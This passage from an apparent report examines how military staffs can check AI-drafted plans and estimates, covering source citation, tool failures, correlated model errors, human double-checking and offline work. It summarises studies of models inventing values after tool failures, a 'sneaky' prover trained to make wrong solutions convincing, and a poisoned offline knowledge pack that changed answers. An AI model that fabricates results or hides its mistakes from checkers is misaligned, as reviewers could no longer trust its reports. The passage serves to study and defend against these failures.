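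#### Giving the model the unit's own documents

A model can cite a passage only if it has the source. In the division exercise that Small Wars Journal described in June 2026, the faculty loaded Army manuals, the corps order and the division's briefing slides, collection plan and target lists into Vantage, an Army data platform. An AI agent then used these documents to play the corps headquarters, with help from one medical service officer who wasn't an expert in intelligence or targeting.

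This shows that a small team can connect a model to a unit's documents. It is a weak test of accuracy, because the agent was inventing much of the enemy situation for the students to react to. If it reported new rocket launchers near the river, for example, they became part of the exercise.

The faculty fed the agent's summaries back into the system, and by the third day it was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Reusing summaries keeps the story consistent in an exercise, but if a headquarters used the same design for real estimates, a guess in Monday's summary could be cited as a source on Wednesday, with a link to a real document. The source field in the record should therefore lead to the original report, and software should flag any chain of citations that ends in something a model wrote.

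### Letting software do the sums

When a language model uses a calculator, a separate program does the arithmetic. Developers give the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. To get a daily fuel total, the model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then writes its answer. Databases and map tools work the same way. The calculator will multiply correctly, but the model can still fail to call it, choose the wrong tool, enter the wrong inputs or miscopy the result.

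*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool. The tool always returned a different value from the one a model was likely to remember, much as a model that had learned the Army's old idling rate for tanks might look up the new one. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used the result properly 86% of the time. It failed to make a valid call 12% of the time, ignored the result just under 2% of the time and almost never invented extra data. Skipped calls are also the easiest of these failures to catch, because an automatic log would have no entry for the figure.

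A log helps less when the model calls the wrong tool or enters the wrong inputs. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) gives a wrong-tool rate of 24% for Grok 4, which is now an old model. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) lists wrong dates, names and filters among typical input errors. In a fuel estimate, the model could use yesterday's LOGSTAT or a neighbouring battalion's. The calculation would run without warning, so the reviewer needs to see the unit and date beside the number.

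Tools can also return bad data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models, which on average accepted corrupted results more than a third of the time with every tool and 68% of the time with web search. Some models expressed doubt about a result in their reasoning traces, or even worked out the correct answer. Prompting the models to verify results reduced the problem.

Requiring a model to state whether retrieval worked before it answers can greatly reduce fabrication when data is missing or unusable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model always admitted that it had no answer. When the tool reported success, the model sometimes gave a value or made up a reason for not having one. It did this in 19% of cases when the data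 was out of date and 45% when it was redacted, which could easily happen with classified reports. The requirement reduced the rate across all the failures from 14.1% to 0.9%. A staff could add it to its instructions today, although newer models may need it less.

An AI agent can compute a correct result and still fail to report it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator that produced very long reports. When they had to look up sections of a report instead of receiving it all at once, they computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends allowing a number into a report only if it matches a verified tool result. Software can enforce this rule by comparing every figure in the draft with the log of tool results.

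None of these measures would reveal a missing assumption. If the model leaves the battalion's own trucks out of the fuel total, every call will still succeed and every figure will match the log. A checker would notice the omission only by using the standing list or knowing the battalion.

### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers could also train models to produce work that is easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model without this goal, rewarding it only for getting grade-school maths problems right. Its answers improved, but people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct.

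The team then trained the model against a much smaller one that judged whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the large model for convincing the small one with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. After several rounds, people found the helpful solutions about as easy to judge as at the start, and the model solved far more problems. The sneaky solutions seemed to get harder for people to catch, although the team warns that this part of the study may have been flawed. If the result is right, training that makes honest work easier to check also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

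Checkable solutions were also much less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for Kirchner's checkable model and 80% for one trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. However, they used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. That test matters because Zhu's team found that merely rewording a rationale doesn't help much.

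In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a wider range of puzzles. On 17 of 40 tasks, rewarding a small model only for correct answers made its reasoning less useful to another model trying to reach the answer from it. Adding a reward for usable reasoning fixed this without lowering accuracy. A test with human readers would again be more convincing.

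Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, ran a study with people, though only ten. They trained models to answer questions about pictures, with larger penalties for the kinds of mistakes people had often missed. Participants then judged whether sentences describing pictures were correct. They caught 70% of the original model's errors, 60% after training for accuracy alone and 77% after training with the larger penalties, when they were also slightly faster. These rates cover only wrong sentences, so they don't show whether people also rejected more correct ones.

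This approach changes which errors remain instead of improving how the model explains itself. That may be the better goal for a staff, since a wildly wrong fuel figure is easier to notice than one that is wrong but plausible. But a staff can't retrain a commercial model, so for now these results matter mainly to developers and to the officials who choose which models the military buys.

### Does the structure help or just look rigorous?

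The structured record gives a busy reviewer more to read, since three sentences became eight rows. If an estimate has 40 claims with four fields each, reading all 160 fields at ten seconds each takes about 27 minutes, before the reviewer opens any reports. Showing full details only for the five claims most likely to change the conclusion cuts the reading to about three minutes, but the reviewer then relies on the software to pick the right five.

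Splitting an argument into small claims can also make it harder to judge as a whole. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could identify some bad arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Spot checks can also easily miss an error. If one of 40 claims is wrong, ten random checks have only about a 22% chance of finding it when the same claim can be picked more than once.

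A more worrying problem is that a record full of labels, dates and links looks like proof, so a reviewer might trust claims in a table that they would have questioned in a paragraph. A model can label a 12-hour-old fuel count as a fact when it is an assumption, or link to a genuine report that doesn't support the claim. Automatic checks can also reject valid claims. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests training models to state intermediate claims that a lightweight checker can test, but warns that a checker without the context may reject claims that hold under a problem's own assumptions. In the fuel example, it might flag a count of 20 tanks as wrong because the battalion owns 28.

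One way to make estimates easier to check is to keep the model from filling in its own evidence. Software can copy the source passage and date from the report and take the calculation from the log, and it should leave the field blank when there is nothing to copy. A reviewer learns more from a blank field next to "all five tankers arrive" than from a confident sentence. Software could also use the date to relabel any fuel count as an assumption once it is more than a few hours old.

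No published experiment seems to have compared the two formats with real staff officers, though it wouldn't be hard to run one with the same planted errors in both, including a missing assumption and a wrong label. The record would probably help most with checking sums and copied figures, and little with the last row of the table, because an officer still has to decide whether five hours of fuel is enough.

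## Dividing the checking among staff sections and independent reviewers

No single officer can check every row of the tank battalion's fuel record well. A logistics officer knows whether the fuel rates are current, but an engineer is a better judge of how long the vehicles will need to cross the ground. A staff can divide the checking by expertise, so that each section checks the claims in its own field, where it is more likely to find an error. It can also have a separate cell check claims without seeing the draft's reasoning, or answer the same question from scratch so that the staff can compare the answers. This independence makes the second check less likely to miss the same errors as the first.

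### Who checks what in one plan

Suppose a model drafts a plan for the battalion to cross a river and keep attacking for 72 hours. The staff could assign its main claims like this:

| Claim | Section that checks it | What that section needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks can use the route | Engineers | Which vehicles will take it (operations) |
| The battalion reaches the river in 72 minutes | Operations | A realistic speed on the tracks (engineers) |
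| The fuel lasts 77 hours with five tanker loads | Logistics | Hours of driving (operations) and the state of the ground (engineers) |
| All five tankers arrive | Logistics | Which roads the enemy can hit (intelligence) |
| Two enemy battalions need 12 hours to attack | Intelligence | The condition of roads and bridges on their side (engineers) |

Even if every section does its own job properly, the plan could still fail because of something in the last column. Suppose the vehicles are to cover 72 kilometres of open country a day, which takes six hours at 12 kilometres an hour. The engineers find that rain has cut the speed to nine and correct the terrain estimate. The drive now takes eight hours. Each hour of driving instead of idling burns an extra 1,640 gallons, so the battalion now burns about 24,800 gallons a day, and its 69,000 gallons last 67 hours instead of 77. The logistics officer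 has confirmed the fuel rates and the arithmetic, which are still correct, but nobody has checked whether six hours is still the right input.

Five sections form ten pairs, and a meeting to compare every pair's work would take too long. Recording which claims use which inputs is quicker. Software could then flag the fuel estimate as soon as the engineers change the speed, but it would miss any dependency that nobody had recorded. One named officer, perhaps the executive officer who coordinates the staff, could make sure that someone recalculates the flagged estimate.

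An independent cell might catch the error without such a list, because it would have to estimate the driving hours itself. But a cell that uses the same reports as the model will repeat any mistakes in those reports. If a company has left the fuel in its vehicles out of its LOGSTAT, the model and the cell will both get 22 hours of endurance instead of 49, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The cell therefore needs a different source for a few important inputs, such as a call to the company.

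### How much a second check adds

Suppose a draft has 100 errors and each of two reviewers catches 60% of them. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the first finds 60 and the second finds 60% of the remaining 40, which is 24. Together they catch 84%, or

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84.

If they both miss the same 40 errors, together they catch only 60% and the second check adds nothing. They could catch more than 84% if each is strong where the other is weak, as an engineer and a logistics officer may be.

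The last column shows how long the second check can take before it uses more time than it saves. It applies the cost formula to the original example, in which the AI is wrong 20% of the time and catching an error saves 240 minutes.

| How the reviewers' misses overlap | Errors caught by at least one | Longest worthwhile second check |
|---|---|---|
| They miss the same errors | 60% | 0 minutes |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 72% | 5.8 minutes |
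| Independent | 84% | 11.5 minutes |
| They never miss the same error | 100% | 19.2 minutes |

The first check is worth doing if it takes up to 28.8 minutes, but even a fully independent second check has to be much quicker to be worthwhile. Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently rejects 5% of sound claims, at least one of them will reject almost 10%.

### Pairs of people watching the same screen

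The best-known experiment on second checkers and automation found no benefit from adding a second checker. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In the experiment, 144 students used a simple flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and got prompts from an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

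On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If two people had erred independently, and either could have stopped the other, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the wrong instructions. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though it could have missed a small one. A 2000 journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, apparently on the same experiment, also reports that teams and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error.

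Telling people that they must verify every instruction didn't help significantly, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. People whose training covered the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

These results fit the cost-benefit account somewhat poorly, since glancing at a gauge takes about as little effort as a check can. But the participants were busy, the pilot with steering throughout and the co-pilot with 75 multiplication problems. The co-pilot also saw the aid's instruction at the same moment as the pilot, so their checks had very little independence. An officer who reads an AI's draft after a colleague has approved it is in a similar position.

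### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, but the evidence that this works is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2020) reviewed earlier research. Only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double-checking, and none found a difference in harm to patients. A trial cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. That is a 29% reduction, about half of what an independent second checker who catches 60% of errors would achieve.

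How nurses carry out the checks may explain much of this. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what the first concluded. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses on children's wards and found that primed checks were very common but no better than a single check at reducing errors or their severity. Another review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, warns that nurses often follow double-checking rules inconsistently, and that a record of a completed check doesn't necessarily mean the second nurse checked independently.

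Much of this research may therefore have measured a weak form of double-checking, so it doesn't show that independent checks don't work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to Koyama's team, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. For a staff, this means the second reviewer should write down an answer before seeing the first reviewer's. Withholding the model's rationale from the second reviewer also prevents it from persuading them.

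### Devil's advocates and red teams

Armies and intelligence agencies sometimes assign people to argue against the prevailing view. A devil's advocate builds a case for a different conclusion, and a red team looks at the problem as the enemy would. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after Egypt and Syria surprised the country in 1973. Hanauer and Connell (2024) report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. Its leader still argued in writing on September 21 and 26 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The leader repeated the argument in a speech on September 26 and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence the next day, but nobody seems to have acted on it.

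The unit's check found the error, but the officials who received the warning kept their original view. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded them. The q in the cost formula therefore has to include the chance that someone acts on what the reviewer finds. A commander could increase that chance by requiring the section that wrote an estimate to answer each objection in writing before the briefing. The case doesn't show how good such units usually are, since people whose job is to disagree will also raise many false alarms.

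American intelligence officials considered a similar unit after the 1973 war but never set one up. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), a CIA journal article, reports that their objections included tight deadlines and the artificial role, which they thought would push people into extreme positions. One official asked what policymakers should do with a dissent that the analysts had no reason to believe. In 1976, outside experts wrote competing assessments of Soviet forces. The groups on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively with the government's analysts. The group on Soviet objectives, a much broader question, wrote a polemic that soon leaked. This suggests giving an independent cell a narrow question with a checkable answer, such as how many hours the fuel will last.

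The worry about artificiality has some experimental support. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person truly disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Genuine dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the role. An earlier study by the team had found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. An officer whose separate estimate gives a different answer has a real disagreement to defend.

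Role-playing can still help. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated opposing positions, but took longer to finish their plans.

### Using a second model as the checker

A second model costs much less than a second officer and can check every claim in minutes. It adds less to the check the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

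*FinGREAT* (2026) tested models on classifying passages from financial documents, and two of the newest, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, erred mostly on the same passages. Of the 43 passages that at least one of them misclassified, both misclassified 27. The two were equally accurate, so each made 35 errors in 483 passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. A staff that used one model to check the other, and missed every error on a passage both got wrong, would catch eight of the 35 errors, or 23%. The true figure could be higher, because the models can give different wrong answers for the same passage, and that disagreement would alert a reviewer. Some of the shared errors may also come from ambiguous passages.

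Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 350 models, reports that pairs on one leaderboard agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

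Adding more models therefore helps much less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they provide as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. (The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors are debatable.) In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges on a different task were worth about 3.5.

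The overlap also depends on the question. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models never all agreed on a wrong answer across 530 maths problems, but they did on six of 198 science questions. In one case, all four gave the energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. A panel could easily make the same kind of mistake about whether "fuel on hand" includes the fuel in the vehicles.

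Different models may be especially likely to make the same errors in forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. These were older models, but the result is a reason not to count three models' agreement about an enemy's next move as three independent opinions.

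#### Choosing a different enough checker

Some pairs of models make different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although the eight weaker models in the test correlated at 0.90 on average. A staff can't assume that result will carry over to its own work.

A checker from another model family is usually the better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking improved results most when models checked answers from other families and least when they checked their own. Stronger models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Checking helped most on maths and logic, which are also the parts of an estimate that ordinary software can check.

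A buyer could also measure how different two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used compression software to compare the patterns in 38 models' writing. The pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their writing predicted this overlap poorly. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way leads to better checking.

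The safest use of a second model is to find disagreements for an officer to investigate. Officers should rarely skip a check because the second model agrees, especially a check for omissions, which models mostly miss. Giving the checker different data may also matter more than using a different model, since any checker needs the latest LOGSTAT to catch an outdated fuel figure.

### Named validators

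People may check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking too. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 60% of errors alone, but each catches only 37% when relying on the other. Together they catch 1 − (0.63 × 0.63), or about 60%, which is no better than one reviewer working alone. An automated aid can have the same effect. In one of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

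Naming one validator for each claim is an obvious remedy but may not be enough. The brigade at Fort Polk relied on its section chiefs in much this way. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

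A signature probably means more when it covers a specific action. An officer who signs "I confirmed the driving hours with the engineers at 1400" has made a claim that is either true or false, whereas "I have reviewed the fuel estimate" commits them to almost nothing. The next reviewer can also see from the specific statement which source to avoid if they want an independent check.

### Hours spent and hours saved

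No published study seems to have compared the staff hours that AI drafting saves with the hours that divided checking takes. In an invented example, five officers would each need six hours to write their parts of a plan without AI, or 30 staff hours in total.

| Work with an AI draft | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing inputs and producing the draft | 3 |
| Section checks, at a cost ratio of 0.3 | 9 |
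| Half-hour meeting of all five officers on claims that cross sections | 2.5 |
| Independent estimates of the three most important claims, by two officers | 6 |
| Total | 20.5 |

The staff saves 9.5 hours, minus whatever it spends correcting errors. If the independent cell wrote the whole plan again, its share would rise from six hours to 30, and the total to 44.5. The cost ratio matters just as much. At 0.76, the figure for the logistics estimate that showed its working, the section checks would take almost 23 hours and the total would be about 34, so the plan would take more staff hours with the AI than without it.

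That comparison slightly favors the handwritten plan, because officers also make mistakes and their work could use an independent check too. Adding six hours to both sides brings the handwritten plan to 36 hours.

The commander may care more about when the plan is ready. The five officers can work at the same time, so the draft, the section checks and the meeting take about three hours instead of six. The independent cell doesn't delay them, because it needs only the questions and can start before the draft exists. The harder problem is finding two officers who know enough to make the estimates and aren't already checking their own section's part of the draft.

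## Checking when the network is down

A staff can divide the checking only while its sections can reach one another and their sources. Jamming, a move to a new site or a strike on a headquarters can cut those links for minutes or days. A drafting model that runs on a computer inside the headquarters will keep writing estimates even when nobody can open the reports needed to check them.

The three captains from the Fort Polk brigade warn in their Modern War Institute article that their tools worked in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment". Cloud models need a connection that the Army may not have in combat, and the captains say that a headquarters that depends on that connection has a new supply need as critical as water or fuel. The same caution applies to the errors their section chiefs caught, since the chiefs also had good connections.

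### How a headquarters gets cut off

In May 2026 the Army used a dozen high-powered jammers against its own 4th Infantry Division during Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026), the opposing force had great success when it only weakened the division's communications. Soldiers who recognised the jamming switched on equipment to find its source, while others thought their gear was faulty and wasted time trying to fix it.

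Partial jamming also makes a reviewer's job harder. When the link works only now and then, one company's evening fuel report may arrive while the latest from another is still the morning version, and a draft can add the two together without any sign of a problem. Everyone knows the reports are getting old when the link fails completely.

Most units have had little practice working when the network is down. Feeney (2026) writes in *Emulating the invisible threat*, an article from the Army's communications research center, that reports of units overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass.

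Headquarters also spread out and move to avoid attack, because their radio signals help the enemy find them. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* cites Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka. A year before Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division fought from three large command posts. DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* describes its staff later working from small sites miles apart, by voice, text and video. If the enemy destroys one site, the others can route messages around it. But a logistics officer who could once have crossed the tent to ask an engineer about the mud now needs the network to ask.

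### Which checks still work

| Means of checking | Does it work without the wider network? | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Printed planning factors | Yes, even without power | Fuel rates and sums |
| Spreadsheet on a laptop | Yes, while the battery lasts | A standard unit's daily needs |
| Paper map | Yes | Distances and slopes |
| Map data on a local computer | Yes, while it has power | Lines of sight and routes |
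| Radio or short text messages to units | Often, but slowly | Fuel on hand and vehicles running |
| Source links and remote databases | No | – |
| Distant analysts | No, unless a backup link reaches them | – |

Barron recommends written planning factors as the main way for battalions and smaller units to forecast, because using the factors requires neither a network nor a computer. The QLET spreadsheet also works offline once someone has loaded it, while the newer Mercury tool needs a connection.

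These tools let a reviewer check the arithmetic and the rates but not the inputs, which took 60 of the 68 minutes to verify in the earlier check of the tank battalion's fuel estimate. A reviewer without a radio could finish the quick part of the check without learning how many tanks are running.

Terrain estimates are easier to check if someone has copied the map data onto a local machine, and the brigade's own scouts can still look at a bridge. Estimates of the enemy are the hardest to check, because they depend on reports and analysts elsewhere.

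#### Checking by radio

Radio calls often get through jamming. In Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), officers of the opposing force at the National Training Center say that even with a wide range of jammers, they can't completely shut down a visiting brigade's communications. Army units plan four ways of communicating (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) and switch to the next when one fails. The backups may be crackly voice calls or short text messages, so everything takes longer.

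The opposing force has also trained AI on videos of visiting commanders' speeches to imitate their voices and give false orders. It could presumably fake a company's fuel report the same way. A reviewer who phones a company for the true figure should therefore ask for a reply from a printed code table before trusting the answer. Every call also gives the enemy another signal to locate, which is a good reason to make one call about the tanks rather than six calls to check everything.

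Barron suggests keeping company reports short enough to read over the radio or carry on paper. The sender should assume a report is lost until someone confirms receipt.

Some of the most useful sources are only a few miles away, so a local network could restore much of the logistics check. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps is evaluating software from Ditto that links radios, phones and drones directly, without a central server. The software could carry a LOGSTAT from a company to its battalion while the cloud is unreachable. It wouldn't retrieve a satellite image from another continent, and the article gives no test results.

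### When the model works but its sources do not

Smaller language models no longer need large data centres to run, though Johansson and Riihonen thought in 2025 that language models required too much computing power to run anywhere else. Tadross, of Scale AI, argues in *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (Nextgov, 2025) that a model on a laptop could still speed up planning when electronic warfare cuts the link to higher headquarters.

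How much accuracy a staff loses by working offline depends on the model and the task. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 20 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size) on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents. They compared the trained model with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The trained model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but they could have missed a real one, since one set had only 142 questions. The researchers work for the company that sells the model, and they keep the questions secret. The original open model generates about 23 tokens a second on a thin consumer laptop, enough for a page of text in half a minute.

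Those questions have answers in official publications. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 136 tactical situations based on real wars. On a scale from 0 to 1, three cloud models averaged 0.77 to 0.84, while three small models on a gaming laptop averaged 0.17 to 0.22. Compressing the small models to use less memory lowered their scores to between 0.10 and 0.15. The small models have only three or four billion parameters, and two of them date from 2024, so a current 20-billion-parameter model would probably do much better. The three AI judges that gave the scores were also among the models tested. Still, the two studies suggest that a local model may describe how to estimate fuel about as well as a cloud model, but be much worse at deciding what a particular battalion should do.

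Newer local models should narrow the gap. In August 2026 EdgeRunner and an Army AI centre announced one that makes up to 37% fewer errors on six Army tests, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. A cut of that size would lower a 30% error rate, for example, to about 19%, but the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. Larger models still seem to do better. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, ran three open models on their own server at a Chinese defence electronics company, and the largest generally wrote the highest-rated reports on simulated battles. A headquarters that can carry a server may therefore get better drafts than one with only laptops.

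A reviewer may not know which model wrote a draft. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* describes a laptop that automatically switches from large cloud models to small local ones when the link drops. The error rate can then rise just as the reviewer loses access to the sources. Every draft should show the name of the model that wrote it and the time of the last connection.

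#### Answering from similar documents

A local model can also search documents on its own machine. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested this on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, with no network access. They stored 950 passages from Wikipedia articles and asked three small models 300 questions. A third of the questions had answers in the passages, a third were on the same topics but had no answer there, and a third were about other articles.

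The models declined at least 91% of the questions about other articles. They declined much less often when the passage was on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, declined 71% of those questions, and 84% with two automatic checks added. A model could likewise answer a question about a battalion whose report never arrived if the machine holds a neighbouring battalion's report.

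Finding the model's words in a stored passage doesn't rule this out. The largest model gave 23 answers to such questions, and 22 matched text in the passages it had retrieved. A reviewer has to confirm that the passage is about the right unit and day. The models were small and about two years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but reviewers will need to make that check with any model.

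#### What the loss of sources does to the choice

The cost formula shows why this situation is dangerous. If the link fails in the original example, a local model with older data is wrong 35% of the time instead of 20%. Checking by radio takes 50 minutes instead of ten and catches 70% of errors instead of 90%. Because the officer also has to hunt for data, doing the estimate by hand takes 120 minutes and has a 15% chance of a mistake. A wrong estimate still wastes 300 minutes.

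| Strategy | Connected | Sources cut off, model running | Sources and model both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the draft unread | 60 | 105 | – |
| Do the estimate by hand | 75 | 165 | 165 |
| Check the draft | 26.8 | 110.9 | – |

When the staff can't reach the sources, accepting the model's draft unread loses the least time on average, even though 35% of drafts are wrong. If the model fails too, officers have to make the estimates themselves. The staff then loses more time, but the share of wrong estimates falls to 15%, and the officer who made an estimate knows which numbers were guesses.

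This doesn't mean staffs should switch the model off. Checking by radio is again the best choice once a wrong estimate wastes more than about 324 minutes (somewhat more if the redone work can also be wrong), and an attack that runs out of fuel would waste far more than that. But a tired reviewer may treat a serious claim like a minor one because the draft looks the same as it did when the network was up.

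### Preparing before the link fails

#### Keep the sources with the estimate

Software can copy the passage behind each claim into the estimate while the link still works. Forty 100-word passages come to 4,000 words, or about eight printed pages, so a staff can also keep a paper copy in case the computer fails.

Larger collections, such as rate tables and bridge ratings, can be carried as what Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call a knowledge pack, a bundle of documents with a digital signature, a version number and an expiry date. They tried nine kinds of bad update on their device. When the device checked only the signature and whether the files had changed, it accepted six, including an expired pack and an older version. When it also checked the version, expiry date and a few other details, it rejected all nine, and the checks still took about five milliseconds. The expiry check works only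 if the device's clock is right.

These checks don't show that the pack's contents are true. When the researchers put false passages into a properly signed pack, the model's correct answers on the targeted questions fell from 30 to none. It gave the false answer 14 times and declined to answer 15 times. An honest mistake in an official fuel table would pass the same checks, so an expert has to review the pack before anyone signs it.

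#### Date every input and work out how long it lasts

A date is more useful if the staff also works out when the figure stops being safe to use. In the earlier record, the tank battalion had 44,000 gallons in the morning and needed about 39,500 at the start of the attack, with five tanker loads to follow. It could therefore lose about 4,500 gallons before the attack.

The battalion burns about 530 gallons an hour when all its vehicles idle and 2,170 when they drive cross-country. The morning fuel count remains usable for eight and a half hours if the battalion is idling, but for only two if it may be moving. After that, someone has to call the companies or assume some of the fuel is gone.

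#### Decide which claims may go unchecked

A staff should write this rule before it needs it. The captains give similar advice about limits on what AI may write, which they want in a unit's standing procedures before "operational pressure tests them". A reasonable rule is that a claim may go unchecked if its worst plausible value wouldn't change the decision, or if the staff could still change course before the error did any harm. For the battalion's plan, that might give:

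| Claim | What to do if nobody can reach the source |
|---|---|
| Daily fuel need | Check it anyway, with the printed rates |
| Fuel on hand | Use the last count until it expires, then subtract the most the battalion could have burned |
| All 28 tanks are running | Accept it for the fuel estimate, but not for the battalion's fighting strength |
| The bridge can carry tanks | Plan on the old rating, but send an engineer before the tanks cross |
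| The enemy needs 12 hours to attack | Plan for nine, and tell the commander why |

Planning for the worst case can put crews in danger unnecessarily. After six hours of silence, the battalion could have burned 13,000 gallons by driving or 3,200 by idling. Planning for the higher figure means sending seven tanker loads instead of five, and if the battalion was idling the whole time, two crews will have driven a dangerous road without being needed. The commander should decide how much of that risk to accept, because the reviewer considers only the fuel.

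#### Practise with the sources switched off

The captains advise brigades to assume that connections will fail, find out which AI tools still work when that happens, and rehearse planning without the tools. They write that a staff that can't plan without its tools has become dependent on AI rather than adopted it. The opposing force at the National Training Center also prepares for network failures. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, says it sends information over all four of its networks all the time, so losing one doesn't slow it down.

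Rehearsing without AI prepares a staff for losing the model, but not for the harder case in which the model keeps drafting and the staff can't reach the sources to check its drafts. To rehearse that case, trainers could leave the local model running, cut all other links, and plant a few errors in the drafts, such as using yesterday's fuel count or a neighbouring battalion's report. No published exercise seems to have done this. The trainers should count the errors that reach the commander and record whether the staff noticed that its reports had stopped updating, since the soldiers at Ivy Mass often didn't realise they were being jammed.
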